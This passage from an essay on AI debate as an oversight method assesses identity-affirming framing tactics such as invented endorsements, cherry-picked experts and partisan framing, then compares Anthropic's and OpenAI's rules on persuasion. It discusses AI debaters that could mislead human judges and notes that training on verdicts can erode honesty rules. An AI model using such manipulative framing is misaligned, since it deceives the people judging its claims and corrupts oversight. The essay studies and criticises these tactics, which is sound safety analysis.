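|---|---|---|---|---|
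| Correcting a false implication | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A true but irrelevant remedy | Passes if complete | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| A real expert chosen for his values | Depends on the other experts | Partly passes | Depends on the other experts | Doubtful |
| An invented endorsement | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A partisan meaning for a neutral question | May pass | Fails | Fails | Fails |

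An honest debater may use identity-affirming framing to correct a false implication. Suppose the opponent has falsely hinted that the factory will have to close if its smoke is harmful. The honest debater can say that closure doesn't follow, and that it wouldn't bear on the medical question if it did. This is the only case that passes every test. The opponent can't expose the frame, because the debater has stated it openly. The framing is also acceptable when the sides are reversed. If a judge who dislikes the company were reluctant to find the smoke harmless, the opponent could fairly tell him that this finding wouldn't excuse the company's low wages.

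Even this correction is risky, because an unwelcome remedy seemed to make hierarchical individualists more sceptical in the climate experiments. A debater that brings up closure in order to dismiss it may give the judge a new worry. Waiting until the judge or the opponent has mentioned closure is safer.

The remark about the filter is true but irrelevant if the debater just drops it into its argument. The opponent could equally mention the families who live on the factory's wages, and the honest side would want the judge to ignore that.

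On a strict reading, the honest debater must therefore give up the remark and lose. It could instead turn the remark into an open correction: "You may be worried that the factory would have to close. It could fit a filter. But neither point tells you whether the smoke is making people ill." The judge then hears both the same fact and how little it proves. This takes more words and may persuade him less than the bare remark would. If it persuades him much less, that suggests the bare remark was influencing him by more than the fact it stated.

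In the wolf example, the debater cites a study because its author raises cattle and the judge comes from a ranching family. If most good studies agree with this one, the choice is harmless, because another author would have led the judge to the same conclusion. If the rancher's study is the exception, the debater misleads the judge even though the author and the finding are real, because the judge will wrongly suppose that people who know cattle have generally reached the same conclusion.

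Identity-affirming framing is also troubling when the roles are reversed, since a debater with a false answer can often find one sincere expert of the right background. Kahan and colleagues suggest that using culturally diverse science communicators can reduce polarization. In a debate, the honest debater could cite a rancher and a conservationist who reached the same finding. This pair would suit judges from either group, and the debater could openly explain why it chose them. A debater with a false answer would usually find it harder to find such a pair, so this approach rewards good evidence.

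An invented endorsement is the easiest case to reject, even though it passes the relevance test that the filter remark fails. If an independent engineer had really examined the smoke and found it harmful, the judge ought to know. The invention is worse than an irrelevant remark because it corrupts the evidence as well as the mood in which the judge considers it. The lie does harm even if the debater is sure of its answer and the judge ends up believing the truth, because the judge would believe it for a reason that doesn't exist, and his verdict would be useless as a check on whether the debater was right.

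An honest debater should not give a neutral question a partisan meaning. In the bridge example, the debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe could describe closing it as a check on a greedy quarry company. If the bridge really is unsafe and the judge distrusts big companies, this framing might win the debate for the correct side, and every word of it might be accurate. The debater should still refuse to use it, even if it expects to lose.

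One reason is that the tactic affects other judges. The next judge may admire the company, and he will then see a question about corrosion as a question about loyalty. Kahan and colleagues want fewer antagonistic meanings, and this tactic creates a new one. The history of the HPV vaccine suggests that such a meaning can be hard to remove. The debater gains one correct verdict but makes later verdicts on bridges less reliable, including those in debates where it has the better evidence.

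An honest debater might be justified in using identity-affirming framing when the opponent has already made the question partisan, since an equal push in the other direction would cancel the opponent's. But the debater can also reply that the facts don't depend on anyone's identity, for example that whether a bridge will stand doesn't depend on who owns the lorries. This reply does less to make the question partisan for the next judge.

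### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic's wording comes close to these tests. It wants Claude to change people's minds only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is "accurate and relevant". Claude may not create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, which would rule out citing the lone rancher as if he were typical. On political topics, Anthropic wants people across the spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair, and it prefers neutral terms to loaded ones where possible.

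Anthropic allows Claude some framing. In one of its examples, a user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity the user didn't have at the time. Anthropic approves of choosing this emphasis for the sake of the user's feelings because it doesn't leave them with a false belief.

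The hard case is a frame that counteracts a bias. Anthropic rules out "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". A debater that mentions the filter uses the judge's loyalty to industry to stop that loyalty from making him dismiss the evidence. Read literally, Anthropic's rule covers this, even though the aim is to reduce the bias's effect on the verdict. The debater can avoid this problem by openly correcting the false implication and asking the judge to set his loyalty aside.

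OpenAI relies more on who gives the instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, the company commits never to let people use the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, but doesn't define manipulation there. Below such commitments, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override, through its own system messages and then developers' and users' instructions, to guidelines that context alone can displace. In March 2026, OpenAI still called the document its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

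OpenAI's rules on persuasion have changed between editions of its Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the first edition. No debater could do its job under that default. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarizes a later edition, which replaced the blanket advice with a principle called "Seek the truth together". Under this principle, models help users reach their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. An honest debater does have an agenda, in the sense that it wants the judge to pick its answer, but the judge knows this and also hears from an opponent.

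*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, also lists a rule in the second edition against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. This rule seems to apply to giving the bridge a partisan meaning to suit one judge's politics, although a finding about corrosion is not itself a political view. Whether it applies to the filter is less clear, because the debater is using the judge's politics without trying to change them.

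The two companies also deal differently with a debater that must defend a false answer. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which speaker and listener both know are not the speaker's own views, and says that a persuasive essay written on request is not a lie. Thezvi's list puts "Do not lie" at the user level, and OpenAI says that users and developers can override rules at that level with explicit instructions. Either approach probably lets a researcher assign a model the wrong side of a debate, provided the judge knows how debates work.

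Neither approach settles whether that model may also use an identity-affirming frame on the judge. Anthropic says its honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, and its rules about harm govern whether Claude may help with deception or manipulation in other settings. It says that creating deceptive scenarios for legitimate safety tests might be fine. By that reasoning, a model could probably use such frames in an experiment that measures their effect on willing participants, but not in a debate that decides whether a real factory is safe. An honest debater has less freedom than a model in either case, because it is speaking sincerely and the honesty rules fully apply to it.

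Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Anthropic also notes that its constitution is written for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a system trained only to debate might fall outside it. Training on verdicts could weaken any such rule further, as Kenton and colleagues found with their "Honest Broker" prompt. Operators who want debaters to respect limits on framing would probably have to check transcripts and penalise violations during training. The reversal test is the easiest to check, because an operator can give the same frame to the debater on the other side and ask reviewers who don't know which answer is true whether they would allow it.
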